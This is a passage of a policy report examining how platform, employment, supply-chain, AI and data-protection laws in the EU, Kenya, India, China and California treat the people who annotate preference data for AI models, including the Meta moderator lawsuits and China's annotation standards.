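It is unclear whether platform law gives extra rights to an annotator employed in a firm's office. If the office is in the EU, the firm could arguably meet all four conditions in the directive's definition of a platform, because it delivers labels online, at a client's request, through the paid work of individuals, and may use software to time and rate them. Parekh and Bell expect the definition to cover businesses that people don't usually think of as platforms. But the directive's preamble describes a platform as having a significant role in matching demand with a person who is available for a specific task. A firm that employs the same team from nine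 to five and gives it whatever work comes in does not obviously do that. National laws and courts will have to settle the question.

The answer is clearer if the firm supplies its staff to another company's platform, as outside companies do for Microsoft's UHRS. The firm may then be an intermediary, and its staff should have the same protection as people who work for the platform directly. They could ask why the software blocked an account or refused their work, even though the firm paid their wages.

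If the office is in Nairobi, the directive does not apply. The ILO treaty might apply if Kenya ratified it, since it also defines platforms and intermediaries broadly. Otherwise the annotator has only her rights under Kenyan labour law. Employee status alone does not guarantee decent pay, as the low wages at Sama showed. Neither the directive nor the treaty directly makes the developer who ordered the data responsible for her working conditions.

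### Would such rules drive the work away?

Employers object that strict rules threaten flexible work. In the ILO negotiations, they argued that automatically reclassifying contractors as employees would undermine the platforms' business model. Parekh and Bell warn that some business models "may no longer be sustainable" in the EU. A platform that had to pay a minimum wage and social contributions might introduce shifts or accept fewer people. It might also stop admitting workers from countries where lawsuits seemed likely.

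An annotation platform can leave a country much more easily than a delivery company can, because people can compare two answers in English from either Lyon or Nairobi, while a courier has to be in Lyon to deliver a meal there. The objection that platforms may leave is therefore stronger for annotators than for couriers, who get most of the attention in the public debate.

The ILO replies that its treaty neither bans self-employment nor prescribes a business model, and that it leaves governments considerable freedom. This is a good answer for the treaty, because the treaty adds little to the cost of freelance labour. Explaining suspensions takes some staff time, but a vendor seems unlikely to leave a country over it.

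The directive could raise platforms' costs, but it still allows genuine self-employment. It does not require fixed shifts, and employees can have flexible hours if their employer agrees.

Low-paid general annotators have the most to gain from employee status, but they are also the most likely to lose work because of it, since they are easier to replace with people abroad. Specialists are at less risk. A developer who needs a French lawyer's judgement has to hire someone who knows French law, and a specialist on $90 an hour already earns far more than the minimum wage. Employee status would still add costs such as paid leave, but the vendor would have few cheaper alternatives.

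There is little direct evidence of how large this effect would be. Spain has presumed since 2021 that platform workers are employees, but only in delivery work, which cannot move abroad. A common minimum across many countries would give vendors less reason to move, which is a good argument for a global treaty. But Convention 193 sets no minimum pay for freelancers, so countries could all ratify it and still compete for annotation work by allowing lower pay.

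## Who is responsible when annotation is outsourced?

Neither the ILO treaty nor the EU's platform directive makes a developer responsible for the annotators its vendors hire. Whoever signed the contract with an annotator, usually the vendor or a subcontractor, normally has to pay her wages. But the developer has often already decided much about the job by setting the price, the deadline and the annotation instructions.

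Suppose a developer pays a vendor $6 per comparison and expects each one to take 15 minutes. The vendor keeps $2, which leaves the annotator $4, or $16 an hour. If the answers are long and a careful comparison takes 24 minutes, the annotator earns only $10 an hour. If a subcontractor also keeps $1, that falls to $7.50. If the annotators are employees and the minimum wage is $13, someone owes them the difference. The developer can reply that it paid the agreed price and did not employ the annotators.

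Vendors have little bargaining power with their clients. Silva of SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that investigates multinationals, found that a single client can account for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue. Large clients spread their orders across many vendors. Amazon appears to use 18 data firms, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. The vendor Telus lists the loss of major contracts as a business risk and expects large clients to push for lower prices.

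Clients also choose which of a vendor's practices to check. Amazon screens the annotation vendors it recommends in its cloud marketplace for cybersecurity and staff non-disclosure agreements, but Silva found no indication that it screens them for working conditions. When annotators and moderators have gone to court, Google and Meta have both argued that the vendor is the employer.

### Suing the vendor

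An annotator's simplest legal claim is against the company that pays her. She can sue it for unpaid wages if she is an employee, but if her contract calls her a contractor, she first has to show that she was misclassified.

California, where several large vendors have their headquarters, makes it easier than most places do for annotators to be classified as employees. Its law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things: that it does not control how she works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that she runs an independent business of the same kind. An annotation vendor would probably find the second condition the hardest to prove, since annotation is what it sells.

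Former workers sued Scale AI in California in December 2024 and again in January 2025, and a similar class action against Surge AI followed in May 2025. The workers say that the companies misclassified them as independent contractors and underpaid them as a result. Both companies reject the claims. The US Department of Labor investigated whether Scale AI complied with federal wage law, but dropped the investigation in May 2025. Cases like these often end in settlements that pay some workers without deciding whether others are employees.

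A vendor can make such suits much harder through its contracts. Silva cites a 2024 investigation by Intercept Brasil, which found that one of the platforms Google used made workers waive their right to collective legal action. A lawyer is unlikely to take a case over $500 in unpaid training, but 4,000 workers with the same complaint together have a claim worth $2 million. The US Supreme Court upheld such waivers in employment contracts in 2018.

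American wage law generally doesn't cover work done abroad. Twenty of the 30 vendors that Silva identified have their headquarters in the United States, but a freelancer in Nairobi who works for one of them can't claim the American minimum wage. Even after a successful suit against a vendor, the developer can offer the next vendor the same price.

### Suing the client in Kenya

The best-known attempt to hold a client responsible began in Nairobi in May 2022, when Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for the outsourcing firm Sama, sued Sama and its client, Meta. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* summarizes Motaung's case and the two that followed.

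Most accounts describe the workers in these cases as content moderators, although Computer Weekly's *Kenyan workers win High Court appeal to take Meta to trial* also mentions data labellers. Annotators face much the same legal problem. Sama employed the people who labelled violent text for ChatGPT under the same kind of arrangement.

Meta first argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because its companies are registered in the United States and Ireland. In February 2023 a judge of Kenya's employment court refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case, partly because Meta offers its products to Kenyans and earns advertising revenue in Kenya.

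By then Meta had decided to close the moderation centre that Sama ran for it. In March 2023, 183 moderators sued over their dismissal. They also claimed that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Meta argued again that it was a foreign company and did not employ them. In an early ruling, before any trial, the judge disagreed and called Meta the "true employer", partly because the moderators did their work in Facebook's own software.

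In June 2023 the court ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators and Meta to provide them with medical and psychological care. Mediation failed that autumn, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of stalling. The moderators then asked the court to hold Meta in contempt, but the court refused in December.

Meta lost its appeal in September 2024, after arguing that Kenya's constitution does not apply beyond the country's borders. According to NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts*, the judges found that the employment court was entitled to intervene because the moderators faced losing their jobs. Both cases could therefore go to trial.

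The two cases have moved slowly since. In February 2026 the court postponed a ruling in both, which delayed the trial (Capital News, *Kenya*, 2026). Another 30 former moderators have sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). That is 120 million shillings each, or a little under $1 million. In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, which Mutemi now leads, was still calling for compensation and for investigations of the companies (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, 2026).

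The moderators have won the right to sue Meta in Kenya, but more than four years after Motaung filed his case, they are still waiting for a decision on whether Meta owes them anything. Facebook paid US$52 million in 2020 to settle an earlier case brought by American moderators who worked for its contractors, according to NZ Herald.

### Would the Kenyan rulings reach an AI developer?

A Kenyan annotator who wanted to sue a developer could use much of the same reasoning. OpenAI, for example, sells a product to Kenyans, so the argument based on Meta's business in Kenya could apply to it. The argument based on software is less certain to apply, because although Microsoft runs its own annotation platform, UHRS, many developers leave the software to the vendor. An annotator who works entirely in Scale AI's software would have to rely on other signs of the developer's control, such as its instructions,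 deadlines and quality checks.

She would also need to know who the developer was, which many annotators don't.

The timing of a lawsuit could matter too. The third Kenyan case against Meta is about hate speech during the war in Ethiopia, not working conditions. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, explains that the court accepted the case because a Facebook review centre was operating in Nairobi when the victims filed it in December 2022. Meta says that Sama stopped this work three months later. A client that had already left might have had a better argument against the court hearing the case, which is worrying because annotation contracts can be as short as six weeks.

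### Kenya's bill on outsourcing firms

Two months after Meta lost its appeal, Kenya's Senate majority leader, Aaron Cheruiyot, proposed a bill that would change who is liable. *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), available from the parliamentary monitoring site Mzalendo, mostly concerns matters such as investment permits and counterfeit goods, but three clauses deal with outsourcing.

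Clause 10 would expand the legal definition of an employee to include people who work "remotely or on-site" for an outsourcing business. Clause 11 would make the outsourcing firm responsible for any claim an employee brings under her contract. The firm could no longer defend itself by pointing out that someone else benefited from her work. Clause 12 would extend workplace safety law to remote locations.

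TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* presents the bill as a measure against outsourcing firms. SOMO's *Kenya* argues that it actually protects those firms' clients, because workers could still sue the outsourcing firm Sama but no longer its client Meta.

Clause 11 supports TechCabal's description because it puts a duty on the vendor. The bill doesn't explicitly rule out liability for anyone else, so a court might still find that a client was the true employer. But a client would certainly argue that parliament had settled the matter by naming the vendor, and the politicians behind the bill have made it fairly clear that they want to help the outsourcing industry. Cheruiyot said the industry had asked for the change. President Ruto told a public meeting in December 2024 that Sama had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda, and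 promised that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". Meta denies having lobbied for the bill.

Ruto also said, incorrectly, that the law had already changed. The *Bills Tracker, 2026* (2026) of Kenya's National Assembly shows that a different bill with the same name became law that month, and the shared name still causes confusion. The Senate did not pass the outsourcing bill until 7 August 2025. According to Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits*, workers' groups had submitted four detailed memoranda and complained that the senators ignored all of them.

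Thirty-six digital workers asked the High Court to stop the bill, but in June 2026 the judge dismissed their petition as premature because parliament was still considering it. In July the bill was at its second reading in the National Assembly, according to The Standard's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*. It still needed the Assembly's approval and the president's signature.

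The bill's supporters have a point about clause 10. Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, says in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) that the old law assumed a letter of appointment and a physical place of work. Remote annotators at outsourcing firms would benefit from clear recognition as employees. Freelancers on platforms might not, because the bill defines an employer as someone who has signed "a contract of service", and a platform will say it signed no such contract. Union leaders have asked parliament to state plainly that people hired online are employees.

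Mutemi agrees that the law needs to cover new kinds of work, but she objects to the protection it gives companies. Parliament could meet most of her objection by adding a sentence to clause 11 saying that the vendor's liability does not remove anyone else's.

### India's platform laws

India has rules on platform work but none written for annotation. In an analysis for The Wire, an Indian news site, two researchers at the Aapti Institute, which also did the research for GIZ's report, discuss the national Code on Social Security and a Karnataka state law. The Karnataka law requires platforms to handle grievances, help finance social security and share information about their automated systems.

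These laws cover platforms, so they might help annotators who work through one but would not help those who do the same tasks in an outsourcing firm's office. Neither kind of law is designed for a chain in which a developer in California hires a vendor in one country that recruits workers in another. The researchers also note a lack of rules on hazard pay, mental health support and telling annotators who they work for.

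India's AI policy treats annotation mainly as a source of jobs. Its 2025 governance guidelines propose a network of data labs to teach people to annotate. They also promise a "people first" approach, but this mostly refers to people who use or oversee AI. The researchers want the government to decide how labour duties are divided between the companies in an outsourcing chain. Kenya's bill does this, and it shows that the proposal's value depends on which duties a government assigns to which companies.

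### The EU's due diligence directive

A third approach bases responsibility on a company's size, whether or not it employs or controls the workers. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, requires large companies to look for, prevent and remedy harm to people in their supply chains. The directive's list of rights includes a living wage for employees and an adequate income for the self-employed, so it also covers freelance annotators.

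Most of a developer's work would be finding out who its annotators are. *Human Layer of AI* (Runyon, 2025) describes a human rights consultancy's recommendations. The developer should trace each layer of subcontractors, because every layer takes a fee, and record how each one pays and protects its workers. It should also examine its own prices, deadlines and payment terms. In the $6 comparison example, the developer would have to notice that the task takes 24 minutes and raise the price. If workers have been underpaid, it should help fund their back pay. If it wants to leave a vendor, it should give notice and help with the transition.

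Partnership on AI's *AI and Human Rights* adds that clothing and mining companies have faced similar problems, so developers don't need to invent new methods. Many large companies already employ people to check their suppliers of physical goods. The Partnership thinks these methods need adapting for psychological harm, which an inspector visiting an office would easily miss.

The EU narrowed the directive considerably in early 2026, before any company had to comply with it.

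| | As adopted in 2024 | After the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Duties begin | In stages from 2027 | July 2029 |
| Right of victims to sue | Common EU rules | Left to national law |

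Silva expects the weaker version still to cover the big technology companies. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon sell far more than €1.5 billion a year in the EU. Whether it covers OpenAI and Anthropic will depend on their EU sales, because the employee threshold does not apply to American companies. It does not cover the French developer Mistral, which has far fewer than 5,000 employees. Most annotation vendors are also outside its scope, even large American ones such as Mercor, for which only EU sales would count.

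An annotator in Nairobi who works for Google could therefore benefit from the directive, even though the platform directive does not protect her. But the 2026 changes removed the part of the directive that would have helped her most, and she may not be able to enforce what remains. A European regulator could fine Google, while her own claim for compensation would depend on which national law a court applied.

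### Should the developer be liable?

The main argument for making clients liable is that they control the conditions that harm annotators. A vendor can't pay for waiting time or limit exposure to violent text if the client's price is too low or its deadline too short. Clients can also pay compensation when vendors may not be able to. If a small subcontractor closes after losing its only contract, its annotators can win in court and still collect nothing.

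A developer that knows the price and the time per task can work out the hourly rate itself. It can reasonably object that it cannot supervise thousands of people it has never met, but that objection is much weaker for wages than for, say, a rude supervisor.

Liability based on control can also discourage developers from helping workers. A developer that requires daily limits on harmful content and audits the vendor's payroll looks more like an employer than one that only sends the vendor a file to annotate. If using its own software makes a developer the "true employer", it can have the vendor supply the software instead. Due diligence law avoids this problem because a large developer has the same duty however little it gets involved.

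Governments give the most weight to the objection that the work will move to other countries. Nation reports fears that a victory for the moderators would make Kenya less attractive to foreign firms, and Gathimba says the government has effectively taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs.

There is some evidence for this, but not much. The clearest case is Meta's move to Ghana, which Mutemi told SOMO has scared other governments. Ruto's account is the source for Sama's threat to move to Uganda, and a company that wants a law changed has a strong incentive to make such a threat.

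In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended a contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Meta had therefore still been buying a great deal of work from Sama in Nairobi more than three years after the moderation centre closed, and while it was fighting the moderators in court, so being sued there evidently did not make Nairobi unusable. Clients also drop vendors where nobody has sued them, as Google did with Appen, so the end of Meta's contract does not by itself show that lawsuits drive clients away.

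Moving the work did not end the lawsuits. Brookings reports that Meta has also faced claims in Ghana, from moderators at Majorel who describe cramped housing and the same kinds of violent material. Brookings is right that suing one company at a time can't fix the whole industry, but a client that expects to be sued in the next country has less reason to move there.

If Kenya alone made clients liable, it would still risk losing annotation work, because comparisons in English are easy to move to another country. The risk is smaller when the country where the developer is based or sells its products imposes the liability, because the developer can't escape it by moving the annotation. The EU directive has this advantage, and restoring victims' right to sue under it would do more for a Kenyan annotator than most rules Kenya could pass alone.

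## How do governments regulate the labels themselves?

Laws on employment, platforms and supply chains are meant to protect annotators. Governments can also regulate the labels annotators produce, through rules on how accurate the labels must be, who checks them and what the annotation instructions contain. China regulates labels in much more detail than the European Union or California, which mostly require developers to describe their training data.

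### China's 2023 measures

China has no general AI law and relies on targeted measures and technical standards, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* explains. The binding rules on annotation are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has a translation.

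Article 8 applies when people label data during the development of generative AI. The company providing the AI service must write clear, specific and workable annotation rules. It must assess the quality of the labels and check a sample for accuracy. It must also train and supervise its annotators, partly to make them more aware of the law.

Inspectors can require a company to explain its annotation rules. Penalties come mainly from other laws, such as those on data security. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can warn the company or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

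The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, including foreign ones, which regulators can block. They don't cover a laboratory that trains a model and never releases it to the Chinese public. Article 8 also applies only to manual labelling, so a developer that replaced all its annotators with an AI judge would avoid these duties, though it would still have a general duty to improve the quality of its training data.

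Regulators see the annotation rules before a service launches. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. A filing guide from Guangzhou's city government lists the annotation rules, the blocked keywords and the company's test questions among the key documents. The company also provides test accounts with and without its extra moderation.

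By 30 June 2026, 988 services had completed this filing, according to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*. The total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Chinese regulators have therefore probably seen more annotation instructions than anyone else. They publish a list of approved services, but the Guangzhou guide does not provide for publishing the instructions.

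### What changed between the draft and the final standard

The interim measures do not define "clear" rules or specify how many labels to check. China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which issues national standards together with the Standardization Administration, added these details in April 2025 in two standards that took effect on 1 November 2025. The main one is SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), or GB/T 45674-2025 (the "annotation standard"). SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025 (the "service standard"), covers generative AI services as a whole.

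SAMR classes the annotation standard as recommended, so ignoring it is not in itself an offence. But companies have a strong reason to follow the service standard, because one of its stated purposes is to support the filing process. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre that translated the service standard, is unsure how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release models quickly.

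SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024) is an earlier draft of the annotation standard and is easy to mistake for the final version. CSET published a translation of the draft in October 2025, when it had not yet found a public copy of the final text. Several clauses have changed since the draft. In the table, "required" marks what anyone who claims to follow the standard must do.

| | Annotation standard, 2024 draft | Annotation standard, final | Service standard, final |
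|---|---|---|---|
| Share of safety annotation | At least 30% of fine-tuning data, recommended | At least 3% of annotated data, recommended | No minimum |
| Safety items for each type of risk | No minimum | At least 200, recommended | No minimum |
| Training and a test for annotators | Required | Required | Required |
| Separate roles | Nobody may have two roles in the same task | Annotator and reviewer must be different people | Annotator and reviewer must be different people |
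| Review of every safety item | Required | Required | Required |
| Batch void if over 5% of safety items fail | Yes | Yes | No such rule |
| Chinese-made annotation platforms | Preferred | No such rule | No such rule |

The largest change is the cut in the required share of safety annotation, from 30% to 3%. The draft lists three drafters, all state bodies or laboratories. The final version lists about forty, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and Xiaomi. Companies had an obvious reason to object to the draft, since they would have had to pay for ten times as much safety annotation, but neither text explains the change.

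The 3% rule is also weak. The final standard requires anyone assessing a project's compliance to look at its share of safety annotation. But the list of results needed to pass does not mention that share, so a project with 1% would not fail on that point.

The recommendation of 200 items per risk matters more for smaller datasets. The service standard lists 31 types of risk, so the recommendation adds up to 6,200 safety items if each item counts towards only one risk. That is more than the 3% target for any dataset with fewer than about 207,000 items. For a dataset the size of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, 6,200 items would be 15% of the data, while 3% would be about 1,200 items.

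### How the standard treats preference comparisons

The draft defined preference annotation as rating or ranking several answers to the same prompt to improve a model through reinforcement learning or other methods. The final version similarly defines it as scoring or ranking a good and a bad answer, or several different answers, according to preference. According to a note, training then makes the model less likely to produce answers like the bad one.

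Both versions illustrate this with a user who is about to visit Beijing and wants to know about the city. The good answer is a long, enthusiastic description. In the draft, the bad answer was short and called Beijing vibrant, charming and worth a visit. An annotator could easily have concluded that longer answers are better, the same bias that NVIDIA's English reward model learned. In the final version, the bad answer advises the user to go to Nanjing instead, and a note explains that this is not useful.

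Annotators must complete training and pass a test before they start. The final version of the test covers the annotation rules, the software, data security, and the ability to recognise safety risks. It also covers relevant laws, which the draft's test did not. Annotators must retrain regularly and whenever the rules change substantially, and those who fail lose their permission to work.

The final standard has four roles: annotators label the data, reviewers check it, arbitrators decide when annotators disagree, and supervisors check samples of everyone's work. The draft would have required at least four people for every task with all four roles. In the final version, the annotator and the reviewer must be different people, but a reviewer could also be the arbitrator. This makes small projects cheaper, but it offers little protection when reviewers settle disputes about their own decisions.

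### One batch under the 5 percent rule

Suppose a vendor delivers 20,000 preference comparisons, of which 600 (3%) are safety items. At least one reviewer has to approve each of the 600. In an example from SAMR's annotation standard, a user asks how to download pirated software. The good answer is a refusal that cites copyright law and suggests free legal alternatives. The bad answer points out how much money piracy saves and offers download addresses. If an annotator marks the bad answer as better, the item fails.

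Five percent of 600 is 30, so if 30 items fail, the vendor corrects them and the batch remains valid, but a 31st failure voids it. The wording does not make clear whether the batch is only the 600 safety items or also includes the 19,400 ordinary comparisons delivered with them. At $6 per comparison, the loss would be $3,600 in the first case and $120,000 in the second, so a sensible vendor would settle this in the contract.

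Chance can also decide whether a batch passes. A careful vendor that gets 4% of safety items wrong on average can expect 24 failures in 600, but has about a 9% chance of exceeding the limit of 30. Under the draft's 30% share, the same batch would have contained 6,000 safety items, and the vendor would have had almost no chance of exceeding the limit of 300. The smaller share saves money but makes the 5% rule a less reliable test of quality.

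For ordinary comparisons, which the standard calls functional annotation, people check a sample from each batch and send inaccurate items back for correction. But if they find any illegal or "unhealthy" content, the whole batch is void, with no 5% allowance.

How strict this is in practice depends largely on the size of the sample, which the standard does not set. If 10 of the 19,400 ordinary comparisons contain forbidden content, a random 1% sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance. A vendor can therefore reduce its chance of finding forbidden content by checking fewer items.

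Neither standard specifies whether annotators are paid for a void batch. An annotator who labelled every item correctly could lose their pay because colleagues made 31 mistakes. The Partnership on AI's rule on paying for completed work would protect this person.

### What counts as safety

An appendix to the service standard lists the 31 risks. Many would be familiar to developers anywhere, such as gender or age discrimination, privacy breaches, and copyright infringement. The list also covers answers that grossly contradict common scientific knowledge. One example of safety annotation involves a user who wants to build a perpetual motion machine.

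But the first group on the list is content that violates "socialist core values", which includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity and harming the national image, alongside terrorism and pornography. CSET writes in its note on the draft annotation standard that "safety" there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and content that makes China look bad. The service standard builds on a technical document from February 2024, also translated by CSET, that already contained guidelines on answering questions about China's political system and history.

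Safety annotation is one way a model learns to follow this list. SAMR's service standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of all 31 risks before any other processing. A developer therefore can't pass by putting a keyword filter on top of a model that gives forbidden answers. It has to change the model itself, and fine-tuning on safety annotation is one method the standard suggests.

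A model that refused every political question would also fail the suggested assessment, which uses two sets of at least 500 questions each. Assessors test the model on at least 300 questions from each set. The model should refuse at least 95% of those from the first set, which covers the political and discrimination categories. It should refuse no more than 5% of those from the second, which has to include questions about China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs.

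A limit on refusals makes sense as a quality rule, because chatbots that refuse harmless questions are annoying and much less useful. Here, it also requires the model to discuss politics in an acceptable way. Suppose an annotator compares two answers about China's political system and prefers the one that includes some common criticisms. If the reviewer decides that the criticisms harm the national image, the comparison fails review, and the training data will record the opposite preference or leave the comparison out.

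### Pay and health

Neither standard has rules on annotators' pay, working hours, breaks or psychological support. The interim measures prohibit endangering other people's "physical and psychological well-being", but that article is about providing and using AI services, and applying it to the people who label the data would stretch its meaning.

The rules on safety annotation could increase annotators' exposure to harmful material. If people do the labelling, at least two of them have to read each safety item, because the reviewer can't be the annotator. The 600 safety items in the example would require at least 1,200 readings. The draft's 30% share would have required at least 12,000, so the cut to 3% may have spared annotators a lot of unpleasant work, whatever the reason for it.

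*Compliance guidelines on data labeling for artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft industry guideline from the China Electronic Chamber of Commerce (中国电子商会) that would be voluntary, mentions health only as something to screen for. People who label highly confidential data would have to pass a political background check, a criminal record check and a mental health assessment, and sign a confidentiality agreement. The guideline has no provision for looking after their mental health once they start work.

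The guideline would also increase surveillance. Under the guideline, offices that handle highly confidential work should have cameras and security staff. People who work from home on less sensitive projects could use a virtual desktop with software that records what they do. Annotation platforms should monitor when and how fast each person works. For secret or high-risk projects, vendors should keep lists of approved and banned annotators. The guideline does not mention a way to appeal a ban.

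A model contract includes some terms that might help annotators indirectly. It forbids vendors from subcontracting without the client's written consent and sets a penalty of 20% of the contract's value. This would make long chains of subcontractors, like the one Huxiu described, riskier for vendors. The contract also charges clients interest on late payments, but this money goes to the vendor.

The China Electronics Chamber of Commerce (中国电子商会) guideline is much stricter about errors than the national standards. Under the guideline, labels should be at least 98% accurate, and a client can cancel the contract if more than 1% are fake. A 98% target makes sense for labels with a right answer, such as whether a photograph shows a bus, but much less sense for preferences, because people in the small memory experiment repeated their own choices only 68% of the time. A vendor can reach 98% on preferences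 only if the annotation rules decide nearly every case in advance, which may teach the model that people agree more than they do.

### Disclosure in the European Union

The most explicit rules on annotation in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 10 requires providers to manage data preparation properly, including annotation and labelling. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Where relevant, providers must also describe their labelling procedures in the technical documentation.

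These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed a delay until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system, so the duties would not cover most preference comparisons that developers buy.

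Since August 2025, the Act has had separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Developers have to keep technical documentation for the authorities on how they trained the model, where the data came from, and how they selected and cleaned it. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, also have to describe how they did any alignment and fine-tuning. This would normally include preference-based training. But the list of required information does not mention annotation instructions, and a developer could probably describe its method without attaching them.

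Developers also have to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, but only in general terms. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

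The EU approach leaves developers free to decide which answers people should prefer, and gives the public little information about those decisions. The summary might show that a developer used data from human annotators, but not whether the developer told them to favour short answers, avoid politics or refuse medical questions.

### Labels under California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 mentions labels directly. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a general summary of the datasets they used, including those for fine-tuning. The law applies to systems released or substantially modified since January 2022.

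The summary must state the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed any, and whether they contain personal information. It must also describe the types of data points, which the law defines for a labelled dataset as the types of labels used.

A developer could comply with this last requirement for HelpSteer3-Preference by writing that the labels are helpfulness scores from 1 to 5 and preferences on a six-step scale. That would be accurate, but it would omit the most useful details, including that correctness comes after helpfulness and that annotators should skip requests for legal advice. The law does not require developers to publish their instructions, the level of agreement between annotators or the number of labels they rejected.

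Like the Chinese standards, AB 2013 and the AI Act's rules on training data set no conditions for annotators' pay or health. A developer can describe its labels fully and accurately even if the annotators were underpaid.

### Better data or official opinions?

There is a good case for regulating how developers produce labels. In Skywork's experiment, human labels improved a model far more when annotators had proper guidelines and could look things up. Clear rules, training and independent review are ordinary good practice, and SAMR's annotation standard makes all three a condition of compliance. Reviewers must not have worked on the batch they check, and they must choose the sample at random. Random checks would probably have exposed the vendor in Huxiu's article that prepared the first 5% of an order carefully and padded the rest.

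China also has an economic reason to care about quality. In a 2025 report, CAICT, a state research institute, describes annotation as a strategic part of the AI industry, and the national data authority issued a policy to develop the sector in December 2024. It is too early to tell how much the standard has helped, because it took effect only in November 2025 and any improvement in a developer's models since then could have many other causes.

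The main danger is that these checks work equally well for any content. A reviewer who can catch an annotator preferring a false answer can also catch one preferring a true answer that the government dislikes. Without a standard, some annotators would prefer answers critical of the government, and the reward model would reflect that disagreement. Very few of those choices would remain in the data under a standard that requires tests on the law, a review of every safety item and a 5% limit on failures.

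Private developers also tell annotators what to prefer. NVIDIA's instructions ranked helpfulness above correctness, and annotators had to follow them even if they disagreed. But another developer can choose a different order, and users who dislike the result can switch to its model. A political rule that applies to every public chatbot in a country removes that choice. The rule may also affect people abroad, because a developer that sells its model in China and elsewhere passes on the same preferences unless it trains a separate version.

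Governments can get better labels without accepting political control. The procedures in the annotation standard are largely separate from the list of risks in the service standard, so another country could adopt separate reviewers, random checks and tests for annotators without adopting any official view of history. But it would have to define safety carefully, because a vague ban on "harmful" answers could eventually have much the same effect as China's list.

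Publishing the annotation instructions would make such control easier to detect. Developers would object that the instructions are trade secrets, and publishing everything could help people get around safety training. Developers could withhold the examples of dangerous requests and still publish the general rules on what makes an answer better, as NVIDIA did. China collects these rules from hundreds of companies but keeps them within the government. The EU and California require public summaries, but these can leave the rules out.

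## What personal data is collected along with the feedback?

Human feedback data nearly always contains personal information at some point in the supply chain. The vendor knows who made each choice and may have pictures of the annotator's screen and face. The choices can reveal the annotator's opinions. When a chatbot user rates an answer, the developer may get the whole conversation along with the rating, including anything private the user mentioned.

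The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all of this data. A company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. The three most relevant here are the person's consent, the need to use the data to carry out a contract with that person, and a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights do not outweigh. Data about health, ethnic origin or political opinions has extra protection, as does biometric data that identifies someone. A company usually needs explicit consent to use these kinds of data, and a legitimate interest is not enough.

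| Data | Likely legal grounds | Main difficulty | Most useful rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators at work: time logs, screen images, identity checks | Contract for what pay requires; legitimate interest for preventing fraud | Face recognition usually needs explicit consent, which is hard to give freely if refusing costs the job | Access, objection, human review of automated decisions |
| Who annotators are: background, and opinions shown by their choices | Contract or legitimate interest for matching people to tasks | Some answers reveal politics, health or ethnic origin | Access, correction, deletion |
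| Users' conversations and ratings | Consent or legitimate interest | Conversations may contain health data and details about other people | Withdrawal of consent or objection, deletion |

A company has one month to answer a request for access, or three if the request is complex. Platform workers may gain further protection from Convention 193's article on personal data and the EU platform directive's limits on monitoring.

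### Opinions as personal data

American research rules leave it unclear whether a preference comparison is information about the annotator, but European law is clearer. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a personal opinion is necessarily information about the person who holds it. The same court ruled in 2017 that exam answers are the candidate's personal data because they show what the candidate knows, so even choosing Spain over England in the football example probably counts as personal data.

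In the 2025 case, an EU agency had passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names. The court held that coded comments may not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the writers. A developer that receives only comparisons and random worker numbers might therefore have no GDPR duties towards the annotators, but a vendor that can match the numbers to names would still have them.

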